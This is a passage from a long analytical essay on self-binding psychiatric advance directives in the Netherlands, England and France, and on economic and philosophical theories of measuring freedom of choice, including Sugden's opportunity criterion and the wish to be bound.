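The statement alone does not allow anyone to treat her by force. If her clinician thinks the circumstances in it have arisen, the public prosecutor has to ask a judge for a care authorisation, the court order that permits compulsory care. According to Internetconsultatie.nl's *Memorie van toelichting Evaluatiewet Wvggz en Wzd*, a government memorandum on a bill to amend the law, the judge must find that the circumstances she described have arisen, that the care she listed can prevent the harm, and that she meets the ordinary criteria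 for compulsory care. Those criteria are that her disorder is leading to serious harm, that no voluntary or less burdensome care would do, and that the compulsory care is proportionate and likely to work.

Some people who use these statements understand them differently. A psychiatrist told van Melle and colleagues that a patient's statement would allow treatment before he met the legal test of serious harm, which was the whole reason for writing it. If the memorandum is right, a statement can't authorise care that the ordinary law would forbid. But a considerable risk of serious harm also meets the test, and a precise account of how a patient's last three episodes developed may persuade a judge of that risk sooner. A statement also gives patients a say in which drugs they get and where they are treated.

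It is also supposed to be faster, since the judge should rule within three working days. But the law does not fully specify the procedure, so to be safe, clinicians often apply for an ordinary authorisation or an emergency order instead. Mania and psychosis can develop faster than an authorisation is granted. A nurse practitioner described a case in which it took more than three days, even though everyone, including the court, agreed that the patient needed care at once.

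A draft bill would set out the steps and allow temporary compulsory care as soon as the prosecutor has applied to the judge, limited to the kinds of care in the application. Ministers sent the draft to the Dutch Supreme Court (Hoge Raad) for comment in May 2025, according to the court's *Advies wetsvoorstel evaluatiewet Wvggz en Wzd*. Van Melle's team has instead proposed that a relative or friend whom the patient trusts apply jointly with her psychiatrist, and that a judge hear the patient and decide within 24 hours.

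### Countries that only record preferences

Dutch patients can also refuse treatment in advance under the general law on medical care. According to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, a comparison of three European countries, doctors may override such a refusal if the patient meets the criteria for compulsory psychiatric care. So Dutch law has a special procedure for a patient to request compulsory care in advance, but her advance refusal of it can be overridden when she becomes dangerous to herself or others. In Germany, advance directives are binding in psychiatry as in the rest of medicine, but the law has no explicit provision for self-binding ones.

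England and Wales are introducing advance choice documents under a Mental Health Act that became law on 18 December 2025. People will be able to use them to record their wishes, feelings, preferences and decisions about future detention or treatment, according to Hill Dickinson's *The Mental Health Bill*, written while Parliament was still debating the plan. Health authorities will have to help people make them. In Wales, the provisions on *Help and information for patients* require health boards to consider the particular benefits of making one within a year of leaving hospital.

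Clinicians will have a duty to "have regard" to the document and, as NHS Providers explains, to give a reason if they don't follow it. This makes it a soft commitment. If the woman with mania had written that she wanted early admission, staff could treat that as evidence of her wishes, but they could detain her only if she met the ordinary legal criteria for detention.

Even this duty has not started. *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025* lists the sections that took effect when the Act was passed and on 18 February 2026, and the list does not include section 44, which contains the duties on advance choice documents. In its *Guidance and resources about the Mental Health Act 2025*, Camden Council expects no substantial changes before 2027, and until then staff have to follow the 1983 Act. The government first has to produce a new code of practice and retrain staff, and Hempsons' *The Mental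 Health Act 2025* mentions a suggestion that full implementation could take ten years.

### What people with bipolar disorder say they want

In 2017 the charity Bipolar UK sent a survey to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed the answers of 932 people who reported a professional diagnosis of bipolar disorder. The survey asked whether it was a good idea for people to state that they want their advance care plan respected even if they no longer agree with it during an episode. Of the 932, 77% said it definitely or probably was, 10% said it wasn't, and nearly all the rest were undecided.

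Gergel and colleagues also studied the reasons 565 of them gave. Among the 463 supporters, 89% said that illness distorted their thinking or decisions, and only 13% mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment or a lower risk of suicide. The 65 opponents were more divided. Half had practical worries, such as the plan going out of date. Two in five said that what they think when unwell can be valid, and as many said that overruling them would violate their rights or dignity. Supporters were more likely than opponents to have been detained in the past (36% against 25%), so their support did not come merely from never having experienced compulsion.

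The 77% figure needs some caution. Only 5.6% of the people on the mailing list, including carers, completed the survey. The question began by saying that some people think self-binding is a good idea, and it did not mention detention or forced medication. An advance care plan can also ask staff to keep a person out of hospital, and one respondent who opposed the idea seems to have read the question that way. None of the respondents was deciding whether to sign a real binding document. The survey is good evidence that many people with bipolar disorder want their view when well to prevail, but weaker evidence that they would sign a document authorising force.

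### A French trial of directives that did not bind

Directives can reduce compulsory admissions without binding anyone. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of 394 adults in Lyon, Marseille and Paris. All had schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder, and had been admitted to hospital against their will within the past year. Half got a form for writing down their treatment preferences, early signs of relapse and ways of coping. They could fill it in with a peer worker, someone trained to support others after experiencing mental illness themselves. The control group was told about directives and could write one without this help. French law had no formal framework for psychiatric directives, so they weren't binding on anyone in the trial.

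| Over the following 12 months | Offered a peer worker's help (196 people) | Control group (198 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a directive | 107 | 14 |
| Used it in a crisis | 29 | 5 |
| Had it followed | 22 | 5 |
| Had at least one compulsory admission | 53 (27.0%) | 79 (39.9%) |
| Had only voluntary admissions | 17 | 0 |
| Had no admission | 126 | 119 |

The offer of help cut the share of people with a compulsory admission by about 13 percentage points but had no significant effect on the share admitted to hospital overall. About two thirds of the difference consists of people who were admitted only voluntarily, which supports Tinland and colleagues' suggestion that directives make people more willing to accept admission in a crisis. People offered help also reported fewer symptoms and more control over their lives. These answers are less reliable than the admission figures because about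 a third of participants missed the final interview and everybody knew which group they were in.

Only 29 people used their directive in a crisis, so staff following written instructions can't explain much of the effect. Talking through past crises with a peer worker may have mattered more than the document. The trial can't separate the two, and it can't show what would have happened if the directives had been enforceable. Enforceable directives might have helped the people who still refused treatment, or they might have discouraged some patients from writing one.

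### Experience with enforceable statements

Van Melle and colleagues studied binding documents by interviewing seven patients who had a Dutch self-binding statement, 13 professionals who had worked with them and one policy expert. Two earlier Dutch interview studies took place before the law existed, so participants could discuss enforceable statements only as a possibility.

Most of the patients and professionals said a statement gave patients more control over their care. One patient said she had felt "less small" because the plan was hers. Some reported that a statement had made force unnecessary because it reminded patients of what they had wanted when well. A psychologist described a woman whose stays in hospital could last twice as long if she waited for medication. In her statement she asked for medication as soon as possible, and that had worked.

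In another case, a woman had asked for medication immediately on admission, but the ward learned about her statement only a week later. A man had written in a legally recognised document that he wanted a drug for the side effects of antipsychotics instead of the antipsychotics themselves. Staff did not follow this request, probably because doing so would have broken professional standards, and he no longer expected psychiatrists to respect his wishes.

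Few Dutch patients have a self-binding statement, and judges rarely authorise care on the basis of one. The memorandum reports that patients had used a related tool, a plan made with their families to avoid compulsory care, in 856 of the 15,239 cases in which judges granted an authorisation in 2022. Van Melle and colleagues were told that many professionals had never heard of self-binding statements or thought them too much work. Some patients may therefore lack a statement because nobody offered them one, not because they didn't want one.

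The seven patients are a poor sample for finding people who regret signing, because they had already chosen a statement, their own clinicians had relayed the invitation to take part, and three worked for mental health institutions. No study described here compared patients who had binding statements with similar patients who did not, so none can show whether enforcement improves patients' health.

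### Whether her signature can count against her refusal

The argument for enforcing the woman's directive has three premises: she had capacity when she signed it, her refusal now comes from her illness, and she foresaw this refusal and said what others should do about it. If all three are true, a judge who overrules her refusal is carrying out her own decision. That would avoid the general dispute over whether the earlier or later self should count, since only her earlier self would have been able to decide.

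The American law professor Rebecca Dresser criticised such contracts in 1982 and 1984. Van Melle and colleagues list objections from her and other critics: that the patient is being paternalistic towards herself, that other people may press her to sign, that staff may activate the directive too early, that she can't change her mind, and that her consent may have expired by the time the directive is used. The people van Melle's team interviewed did not raise most of these objections, and the team takes this as a sign that they don't apply in practice. That conclusion is too strong, because the team interviewed only 21 people, most of whom had reason to favour the directives.

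An independent doctor can check whether a patient understands the directive she is signing, but it is much harder to check that she is signing because she wants to. She may depend on her clinician for treatment and on her family for a home, and both may press her to sign because they are tired of her crises. Only four of the 565 people in Gergel and colleagues' study mentioned pressure, but one opponent of these directives described a "very controlling" family. Another said that mania made them happy and productive, and that they expected a psychiatrist to try to get them to agree to hospital treatment for it anyway.

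The Dutch rules address this risk only in part. The doctor's report covers capacity, and the patient can ask an official patients' adviser for help with the document. A psychologist in the Dutch interviews described a woman with an intellectual disability whose partner and clinicians were meant to check each other's influence, but this protects her only if the partner and clinicians disagree. A peer worker with no stake in the outcome, as in the French trial, seems a better safeguard, and a private conversation with the independent doctor would take little effort.

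**Foresight.** People with experience can still forecast badly, as the gym members who overestimated their attendance did. But the woman only has to predict that she will refuse help when manic, as she has done three times. The details of an episode and its treatment are harder to predict. One psychiatrist worried that a patient's next psychosis might look different from the last, or that the drug she had chosen would be unavailable. Another patient said she learned more every time she fell ill and added it to her statement. This suggests that a directive suits people who have had several similar episodes, and that they should review it after each new one.

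The same requirement excludes many people who might benefit. A patient who doesn't believe that she becomes ill will see no reason to sign a directive, much as a naive person sees no use for a savings lock. Only the ordinary law on compulsory treatment will protect her.

**Refusing with capacity.** Treatment is most useful early in an episode, when it is least clear that the patient has lost capacity. One Dutch patient's statement said that "a bit of excitement is still okay", and she admitted that it was hard to tell where that ended and illness began. Clinicians can miss the change too. Another patient's sister warned a clinic that the patient was getting ill. Staff replied that they had seen nothing wrong the day before, but within a few weeks the sister turned out to be right. If staff act on every such warning, they will sometimes detain someone who is only in a good mood.

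Most supporters in Gergel and colleagues' study described falling ill as a definite shift, and only 12 of the 565 people worried that staff might act before capacity was lost. Gergel and colleagues find this reassuring. But even if patients can say afterwards when the shift happened, a psychiatrist may not have been able to see it at the time.

Some writers would enforce a directive even against a patient who still has capacity. They can then no longer justify overriding her refusal by saying that illness explains it, only by pointing to her earlier agreement. Earlier agreement is not enough elsewhere in medicine, where a patient who has signed a consent form for surgery can still refuse at the door of the operating theatre. Enforcing the directive would therefore give psychiatric patients less freedom than other patients.

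The Dutch law does not list loss of capacity among the conditions for using a self-binding statement. But a general rule in the law requires staff to honour a patient's wishes about compulsory care unless she can't weigh her interests reasonably and her wish goes against them, or unless her life is in acute danger or she poses a considerable risk of serious harm to others. So a refusal she makes with capacity seems to keep some force.

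The United Nations committee on disability rights rejects the argument's premise that impaired capacity can justify overriding anyone. It supports planning in advance but wants to abolish involuntary treatment. Its position is hard to reconcile with the survey, in which hundreds of people with the disorder said that their own capacity fails and that others should then act on their earlier wishes.

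Several supporters of these directives said that they become someone else when ill. One wrote of being "a different person with different thoughts, feelings and reactions". Taken literally, this undermines the directive, because one adult can't consent to treatment on behalf of another.

The philosopher Derek Parfit made the literal reading harder to dismiss. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he argued that what matters in a person's survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories, intentions and character, which can be stronger or weaker. In one of his examples, a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals signs a self-binding contract that gives away the land he will inherit and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her later, because he would regard a man without those ideals as no longer himself. Parfit thought she might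 reasonably feel that the older man could not release her from a promise she had made to the younger one. But if the two men are so different, it is unclear why the younger should decide what happens to the older one's land.

The woman with mania is in a different position, because her episode ends. After a few weeks or months she remembers signing the directive, returns to the same family and job, and has to repay the debts. She is closely connected to the woman who signed, even if neither feels much in common with the woman who refused treatment in between. If the manic woman were somebody else, the case for treating her would have to rest on the harm she does to the woman who will return, and the signed directive would not strengthen it. The objection is much stronger for dementia, where patients do not return to their earlier point of view, and Dresser later applied it there.

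A closer parallel to the nobleman's lasting change of heart is a patient who signs a directive at 30 and, while well, gradually comes to value her manic periods. Her refusal at 40 would reflect what she now thinks, even if mania also affected how she expressed it. The Dutch requirement to state how long a directive remains valid gives her some protection, provided the period is short. She would be better protected if she could also withdraw the directive when well without anyone else's signature.

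## Measuring freedom of choice when more is not always better

A woman who signs a self-binding directive gives up some freedom because she expects to be better off without it. This assumes that a menu can offer less freedom and still be better for the person choosing from it. Since the 1980s, economists and philosophers have tried to define exactly when one menu offers more freedom than another. Much of their work responds to a short mathematical result about counting options.

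### From three conditions to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three plausible conditions for ranking menus by the freedom they offer:

1. All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, since none of them offers a choice.
2. A menu of two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change how they rank, and neither does removing an option that both contain.

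Anyone who accepts all three has to rank menus by the number of options. For example, one menu might have tea and coffee, and another juice and milk. By the first condition, tea alone offers as much freedom as juice alone. Adding coffee to both keeps them equal, so tea and coffee offer as much as juice and coffee. Coffee alone also offers as much as milk alone, and adding juice to both makes juice and coffee equal to juice and milk. Tea and coffee therefore offer as much freedom as juice and milk. Repeating the argument one option at a time shows that any two menus of the same size are equal.

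Menus of different sizes can be compared using the second condition, which ranks tea and coffee above tea alone. Adding milk to both menus ranks tea, coffee and milk above tea and milk. Since all menus of two offer equal freedom, any menu of three offers more freedom than any menu of two. Repeating this step shows that any menu of four offers more than any menu of three, and so on.

*Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster 2010) works out how much each condition contributes. If the second condition said only that menus of one and two options can be compared, without saying which offers more freedom, three rankings would be possible: more options could mean more freedom, less freedom, or no difference. So the result doesn't prove that more options mean more freedom, because the second condition assumes it for the smallest menus and the third extends it to the rest.

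Foster also weakened the conditions so that a second option need not increase freedom but never reduces it, and so that the third condition covers adding options but not removing them. These weaker versions also allow rankings that count options up to some number and ignore the rest. Someone who thinks 24 jams offer no more freedom than 10 could accept such a ranking.

### The blue train, the red train and the car

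Suppose a traveller can reach the next town only by a blue train, and then gets a second option, either a red train that is otherwise identical or the use of a car. If we measure her freedom by counting her options, either addition increases it equally, but the red train adds almost nothing.

The third condition causes the problem. Under the first, the blue train alone offers as much freedom as the car alone. Under the third, adding the red train to each keeps them equal, so the two trains offer as much freedom as the red train and the car. But the red train is worth much more to someone who has no other train, and the third condition doesn't account for that.

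Counting also ignores quality, so a menu with only a rotten apple gets the same score as a menu with only a good one. Foster thinks counting makes sense when we know only how many options there are, but is hard to defend once we know what the person prefers.

Counting options still has defenders. Garnett (2015), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, argues that liberals who want to stay neutral between ways of life should keep a pure count as one component of the ranking. Scoring an evening at the opera above an evening of darts already favours one way of life over another. Garnett considers the objection that nobody can count options without first deciding what makes two options different, and the train example shows why that decision matters.

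### Measures that look at what the options are

Amartya Sen holds that freedom depends on how valuable the options are. In a ranking he proposed in 1991, one menu offers at least as much freedom as another if each option on the second can be paired with a different option on the first that is at least as good. This amounts to comparing the best option on each menu, then the second-best, and so on.

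Adding an option can't lower a menu's place in the ranking, because all the old pairings remain available. For the diner who values fish at 6, soup at 4 and, before dinner, cake at 3, adding the cake changes the list from 6 and 4 to 6, 4 and 3. By this ranking she has gained freedom, although she would rather have a menu without the cake. Foster notes that Sen later tried a stricter definition, on which a menu offers more freedom only if it is better at every position, including the first. The cake would then count as neither a gain nor a loss.

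Measures that use a person's own preferences have another problem. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (Costella, 2023) describes Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government bans medical education, and Bob comes to prefer farming. If only his favourite option counts, the ban doesn't reduce his freedom once he has changed his mind, which seems wrong. By the same measure, a casino ban doesn't reduce the freedom of a former gambler who no longer wants to gamble, which seems more acceptable. Their preferences alone don't show that Bob resigned himself to a loss while the gambler recovered.

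One answer, which goes back to *Evaluating choice* (Jones and Sugden, 1982), is that an option adds to freedom if someone with reasonable preferences might choose it from the menu. Medicine then counts for Bob whatever he now says, and a rotten apple doesn't count beside a good one. However, Costella reports that no definition of "reasonable" has won general agreement, and that deriving a person's reasonable preferences from her deeper values requires knowledge that she and others may lack.

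Foster considers all the preferences a person might have when the time comes to choose. This is close to the preference for flexibility that Kreps described. One menu offers more freedom than another if it is at least as good under every one of these preferences and better under at least one. Adding an option can't make a menu worse under any of them. But a craving for cake is one of the preferences the diner might have when the waiter arrives, so adding cake again counts as a gain in freedom.

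Clemens Puppe gave these ideas a common form in 1996. He called an option essential if removing it from the menu would reduce freedom, without specifying why. *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings* (Puppe and Xu, 2010) uses this notion to compare any two menus. Puppe and Xu merge the menus, find the essential options in the merged menu, and count how many of them each original menu contains. A menu therefore always ranks at least as high as any smaller menu it contains. Puppe and Xu call it uncontroversial that more opportunities never reduce the freedom to choose.

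Their rule can still rank sets of options in a circle. Suppose reasonable travellers disagree about which of three slow buses is best, but all prefer an express bus to any of the three, and some would rather take a car or a bicycle than any bus. The three slow buses then beat the car and the bicycle by three essential options to two, and the car and the bicycle beat the express by two to one. But the express beats the three slow buses by one to zero, because nobody who could take the express would want a slow bus. The rule also doesn't solve the problem of the trains. If some people like red trains and others like blue ones, both trains are essential, and each counts as much as the car.

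Under measures of diversity, a second train that differs only in colour adds little to a menu. In a theory developed by Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe, a menu's diversity is the total weight of the features its options have, counting each feature once. If rail travel has a weight of 5, car travel 5 and each colour of train 0.1, the blue train alone scores 5.1. Adding the red train raises the score to 5.2, and adding the car instead raises it to 10.1. Since no feature has a negative weight, adding an option can't lower the score. A tempting option adds most when it is unlike everything else on the menu, so cake adds more to a menu of soups than another soup would.

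### A casino next door

A man who used to gamble away his wages has not placed a bet for two years. He spends his free evenings at home, at the cinema or playing football. Then a casino opens next door, and nothing else in his life changes.

| Measure | Effect of the casino on his score |
|---|---|
| Number of options | rises by one, as it would for a library |
| His best option, as he sees it beforehand | no change |
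| Sen's 1991 ranking | rises, even if he ranks the casino last |
| Options a reasonable person might choose | rises, unless preferring the casino would be unreasonable for him |
| Diversity | rises, by more if the town has nothing similar |

None of the scores falls, yet he may well be worse off. He may go in and lose his wages, or he may stay out, in which case the effort of resisting may spoil every evening, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model. There is no contradiction as long as freedom and welfare are separate things, since the casino can then give him more freedom of choice and still be bad for him.

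One could instead build the harm into the measure, so that his freedom falls when the casino opens. But then a relative who locked him in the house every evening would increase his freedom whenever he would otherwise have gambled. Locking him in might be justified, but whoever does it should admit that it takes something from him. Keeping freedom and harm separate also leaves room for disagreement about how much freedom is worth. Costella argues that freedom matters partly because people express what they care about by turning options down. On that view, the casino gives the man something even if he never enters it, because staying at home now shows his resolve, though he may reasonably prefer not to have to show it.

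A more serious objection is that a man overcome by a craving isn't really free. Sen separates the opportunities a person has from the process by which he chooses. Foster, who follows Sen, gives examples of a flawed process, such as other people choosing on someone's behalf or distorting his preferences. If the sight of the casino takes away some of the gambler's control, he has more opportunity but less freedom in the process of choosing, a loss that no measure of the menu would show.

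The measures rise or stay level when an option is added only because they assume that the person is in full control. Foster shows that if chance picks from the menu, adding a worse-than-average option lowers the menu's expected value, and if an enemy picks, every addition is useless or harmful. He sets these cases aside because they don't describe a person choosing freely. But someone who foresees her own present bias is in a similar position on Monday, because her Tuesday self, who has different priorities, will pick.

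There is some evidence that people separate freedom from welfare in practice. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare the insurance plans of two patients who needed the same minor operation. Each plan listed one to three hospitals, rated for staff and comfort. Participants said which patient had more freedom of choice and, separately, which had the better plan.

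When one plan offered three mediocre hospitals and the other a single excellent one, 68.5% of participants said the patient with three had more freedom, but 72.5% preferred the plan with one. In another question, both plans included the same two good hospitals, and one plan also included a very bad hospital, rated 20% for staff and 30% for comfort. Although 55% said the longer list gave more freedom, only 25% thought it was the better plan, and 28% thought it was worse. Across all 15 comparisons, Ferreira and colleagues classed 68% of people as judging freedom mainly by the number of options, but only 16% as judging which plan was better that way.

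Not everyone distinguished freedom from welfare. About 15% said that adding a very bad hospital to the list gave the patient less freedom, compared with 6% or 7% when the added hospital was a good one. People also gave freedom some value in itself. In nearly half of the cases where they thought one patient had more freedom but no better hospital to choose, they rated that patient's plan higher. Participants were judging other people's menus, and nobody is tempted by a bad hospital, although some participants may have worried that the patient would choose it by mistake. A survey about tempting options such as casinos might well show a wider gap between freedom and welfare.

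### Menus that only partly overlap

The gambler might say instead that he has gained a casino but lost the option of an evening at home with no casino next door. On that description, neither menu contains the other, so the principle that extra options never reduce freedom doesn't apply. But if every option is defined partly by what else was available, no menu ever contains another, and the principle never applies. Still, many real changes do replace some options with others, and comparing those menus requires another method.

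One method would be to measure the freedom in each menu. Robert Sugden once favoured something similar, and in *Measuring Opportunity* he proposed measuring how much opportunity a person has to satisfy preferences in general, whatever her own are. By 2003 he had given up on measurement, and the subtitle of *Opportunity as a space for individuality* (Sugden 2003) refers to opportunity's "value and the impossibility of measuring it". One reason, given in *Opportunity as Mutual Advantage* (Sugden 2010), is that measures based on a menu's contents leave out open-ended opportunities. Someone who is free to start a business or strike any bargain that another person will accept has options that nobody could list in advance, so nobody can count or weigh them.

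Sugden can hold that more opportunity is always in a person's interest without measuring opportunity, because a menu has clearly grown if it adds options and keeps all the old ones. For reforms that remove some options, *On Sugden's normative economics and the comparison of non-nested opportunity sets* (Crettez 2022) suggests a two-part test. People must still be able to make the choices they made before the reform, and the new arrangements must meet a condition of Sugden's that, roughly, every group can make any exchange that all its members want.

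Crettez applies the test to free trade. Suppose a family with an income of 30 buys 10 sacks of wheat at 2 each and 10 yards of cloth at 1 each. Free trade raises the price of wheat to 3, so the same purchases would now cost 40. The government gives the family 10 and takes 10 from the farmer who sold it the wheat, since he now earns 10 more for the same sacks. Such payments add up to zero across the country, because every sack one person bought was sold by another.

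The family can now buy exactly what it bought before, or up to 40 yards of cloth instead of 30. But it can no longer afford 15 sacks of wheat, so neither menu contains the other. Crettez answers that the family chose not to buy 15 sacks when it could, and should take responsibility for that. This answer is weak for anyone whose reason for valuing opportunity is that preferences change, since the family might want the 15 sacks next year.

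A tax on tempting goods does badly on the first part of the test. In the earlier example, where a treat carries a tax of 2 and everyone gets back 1.2, people who bought the treat before lose 0.8 if they keep buying it. The government could refund 2 to everyone who used to buy it, whether or not they still do. The tax would still discourage them, since they would keep the refund if they stopped. But 140 people bought the treat before the tax and only 120 buy it afterwards, so the government would pay out 280 and collect 240. Unlike the transfers in the trade example, these refunds don't pay for themselves, because the tax is meant to make people buy less.

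The casino passes the first part of the test because the gambler can still spend his evenings at home, at the cinema or playing football. The test doesn't take into account how likely he is to do so.

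## Whether the wish to be bound defeats the opportunity criterion

A former gambler wishes the casino next door had never opened. Robert Sugden's opportunity criterion implies that its opening was in his interest, because he can still do everything he could do before and can now also bet there. If he still wants the casino gone after thinking it over calmly, then either he or the criterion is wrong about his interests.

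### Why Sugden judges policies by opportunity

Economists usually judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences. Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, objects that people often lack preferences stable enough to serve as a standard. He cites an experiment in which people heard an annoying noise and were asked whether they would hear it again for a sum made from the first three digits of their social security number. They then named the lowest payment they would accept for more of the noise. Those with numbers above the median asked for 60% more than the others, although they knew where the first sum had come from. Neither a high nor a low price is unreasonable, but a price that depends on someone's social security number can't measure how much they value silence.

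Sugden still thinks it is good for people to be able to act on such preferences. He imagines going into a shop for a newspaper on a hot day and noticing some chilled cans of a sweet drink. He normally dislikes sweet drinks, but he is thirsty, and after some hesitation he buys one. He would not have bought it if the cans had been on a lower shelf, but he still values having been able to. Economists call it consumer sovereignty when producers supply whatever people want and will pay for, whether or not people have good reasons for wanting it.

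Sugden addresses citizens looking for public rules they can agree on, and he tries to give each of them reasons from their own point of view. He calls this approach contractarian, in contrast to advising a government on what would be best for society as a whole. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, a defence of his 2018 book, Sugden compares the citizen to a 30-year-old choosing a pension plan. She doesn't know whether she will later want to take a cruise, pay for care or leave money to stray dogs, but she can still tell that a larger pension is better. Citizens can likewise agree that more opportunity is in their interest without agreeing on what to do with it.

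The comparison helps Sugden less than it seems to, because pensions normally lock money away until old age. A saver who applied the opportunity criterion strictly would always prefer a fund of the same size that she could empty earlier. Some savers prefer the restriction. Beshears and colleagues found that an account that banned early withdrawals attracted more deposits than one that charged a 10% penalty for them.

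The criterion also depends on a view of what a person is. Sugden's "responsible agent" treats the preferences she will act on in future as her own, even if she can't predict them and wouldn't like them now. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, a 2015 reply to his critic Christian Schubert, Sugden describes this as delegating decisions to her future self. She can still deliberate, cultivate better tastes, or keep a resolution by willpower, which Sugden and Schubert call self-command. But she has no wish for self-constraint, which means restricting her own future options.

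### Why the option to bind oneself comes out as worthless

*The value of opportunities over time when preferences are unstable* (Sugden, 2007) proposes a principle for valuing choices over several periods, which implies that an opportunity to constrain oneself has zero value. Sugden's 2005 paper contains the same reasoning, which also applies to the treat example. If a person asks on Monday for a block on Tuesday's treat, she can only go without it on Tuesday. Otherwise she can eat it or refuse it.

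1. Compare the two outcomes. She might prefer either one when Tuesday comes, so neither is worse on every preference she might have.
2. Compare Tuesday's menus. One menu is at least as good as another if, for each option on the other, it has something at least as good on every preference she might have. The menu of eating and refusing includes refusing, and it adds something she might want, so it is better than the menu of refusing alone.
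3. Compare Monday's choices by the same rule, with menus as the options. If nobody offers a block, she will have the longer menu on Tuesday. If somebody does, she can choose between the longer menu and the shorter one. Since the shorter one is worse, being able to choose it adds nothing.

In symbols, with Monday's choices in the outer brackets, Tuesday's in the inner ones, and =* meaning "exactly as good as":

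{{eat, refuse}, {refuse}} =* {{eat, refuse}}

With a pleasure of 6, a harm of 8 and a β of 0.5, she would pay up to 1 on Monday for the block. Sugden's rule still values the block at zero because it is built on the assumption that a shorter menu can't be better. He accepts that this follows inescapably from his conception of value, so the zero can't count as evidence against someone who wants the block.

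Sugden designed the rule for a different kind of case. Joe can buy a lottery ticket for £11 that has a one in 100 chance of winning £1,000, and he can later sell it back for £9. He takes more risks when he is unhappy, so he may buy the ticket in a bad mood and sell it in a good one, losing £2. An economist might treat the two moods as two people and weigh their interests against each other. With the values Sugden assigns to them, Joe would always do best if somebody stopped him from either buying or selling. Sugden replies that Joe wanted each trade when he made it and can value having been free to make both.

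That is persuasive for Joe, who doesn't disown either mood, but the person with the treat hopes on Monday not to act on the preference she will have on Tuesday. Sugden left such cases out of the 2005 paper. He even suggested that someone who enjoys a moderate amount of alcohol might support laws against making serious long-term decisions while drunk.

### The objection and Schubert's alternative

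The case against the criterion has three premises:

1. The criterion has to be one that each citizen could accept, on reflection, as an account of his or her own interests.
2. Some citizens, on reflection, want fewer options in some part of their lives.
3. Someone who wants fewer options can't accept that having more is always in her interest.

If all three are true, some citizens can't accept the criterion. Sugden can hardly give up the requirement that each citizen be able to accept it, because that requirement distinguishes his approach from advising a government. He could more easily question how many people want fewer options, and whether accepting a criterion means agreeing with it in every case.

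People do accept rules that are occasionally wrong. Someone who wants to be bound only when a colleague brings in biscuits could still be happy for governments to assume that she wants more options, since the assumption would nearly always be right. The former gambler has much less reason to accept it. The criterion may be right about nearly everything he buys, but one mistake about casinos could harm him more than all the rest benefits him.

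Schubert's *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015) argues that the responsible agent is not a convincing role model for citizens who have to agree on rules. Sugden's standard presupposes that people unsure of their future preferences will reject all self-constraint, an assumption that Schubert thinks lacks psychological substance. According to Sugden's reply, Schubert believes that many people want constraints that make their lives more coherent, spare them too much choice, or protect them from strong passing emotions.

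Schubert would replace the criterion with an "opportunity to learn", which judges institutions by whether they let people try out and learn new preferences, rather than whether they let people satisfy whatever preferences they have. An addiction that leaves a person wanting only one thing would then count against the institutions that encouraged it, while a restriction that kept her free to develop other tastes could count in an institution's favour.

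Sugden doubts that this is why people want to be bound. He suggests that smokers and drinkers are more likely to be thinking of lung and liver disease. He also compares a supermarket that sells what a shopper normally buys with a small shop full of esoteric products she has never tried. Most people would choose the supermarket for their weekly shopping, so the opportunity to learn can at best supplement ordinary opportunity. He is right about that, and Schubert's criterion also leaves out many ordinary commitments. The diner who avoids chocolate cake isn't trying to learn anything, and neither is a mother who locks up money for school fees.

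### Sugden's reply that such cases are exceptional

Sugden accepts that some people would choose to have others restrict them, for example to resist impulses to consume something harmful and addictive. He says that a contractarian has to take account of this, whether or not he admires the motive. But he maintains that these cases are exceptional, and that the opportunity criterion represents most people's interests accurately enough most of the time. He adds that it may need amending before everyone could accept it for cases of self-constraint. He also says that he may have been wrong to present the responsible agent so uncritically while recommending the criterion to everyone.

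Sugden also replies that the criterion is meant to guide public policy. Whether a person is wise to cut up her credit card is her own business, but a government has to decide whether to support a restriction on her today because she wanted it yesterday. On Sugden's account, people can buy both commitments and ways out of them in markets, so some commitments will work only if the law forbids certain voluntary transactions, which would limit other people too.

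This reply only partly answers the objection. A citizen can keep cake out of the house whatever the law says, but a locked account is useless unless the bank may refuse her withdrawals, and a Dutch self-binding statement needs a judge. The burden on others varies. If casinos had to turn away anyone who had asked to be barred, other gamblers would lose little more than the time it takes to show identification. Banning all cigarette sales to help some smokers keep their resolutions would place a heavy burden on other smokers.

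### How rare the wish is

In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, Sugden (2016) explains why he thinks people seldom blame their own lack of self-control. He imagines Jane, who is seriously overweight and usually takes cream cake rather than fruit in a cafeteria, although she knows what dieticians advise. If a questionnaire asked her why, she could say that she always resolves not to have cake and then can't resist it. But she could also say that living to a great age doesn't appeal to her, that she will eat better in a few years, that her friends eat just as much sugar, or that her grandparents were fat and lived long lives. Sugden guesses that most people would choose answers like these, which don't admit to a mistake. Even someone who breaks her resolutions might say that she doesn't believe in being obsessive about them.

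Sugden had no data, but Sunstein (2017) collected some in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*. He told about 200 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, that many people believe they have an issue with self-control, "whether large or small", for example with eating, smoking, drinking or saving. He then asked whether they had any such issue themselves. Of the respondents, 70% agreed (55% somewhat and 15% strongly) and 22% disagreed.

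Sugden (2017), in a reply also called *Better off, as judged by themselves*, said that this sets the bar very low, since one small issue in any part of life is enough for someone to answer yes. He also pointed out that opening with what "many people believe" encourages people to agree. Both criticisms are fair. People with a self-control problem also may not want fewer options, because many would rather try harder. Sunstein also found that large majorities in several countries approve of nudges towards healthy living, but this is weak evidence that people want to be bound. A nudge changes how a choice is presented and leaves every option available, so someone could approve of nudges and also accept the opportunity criterion.

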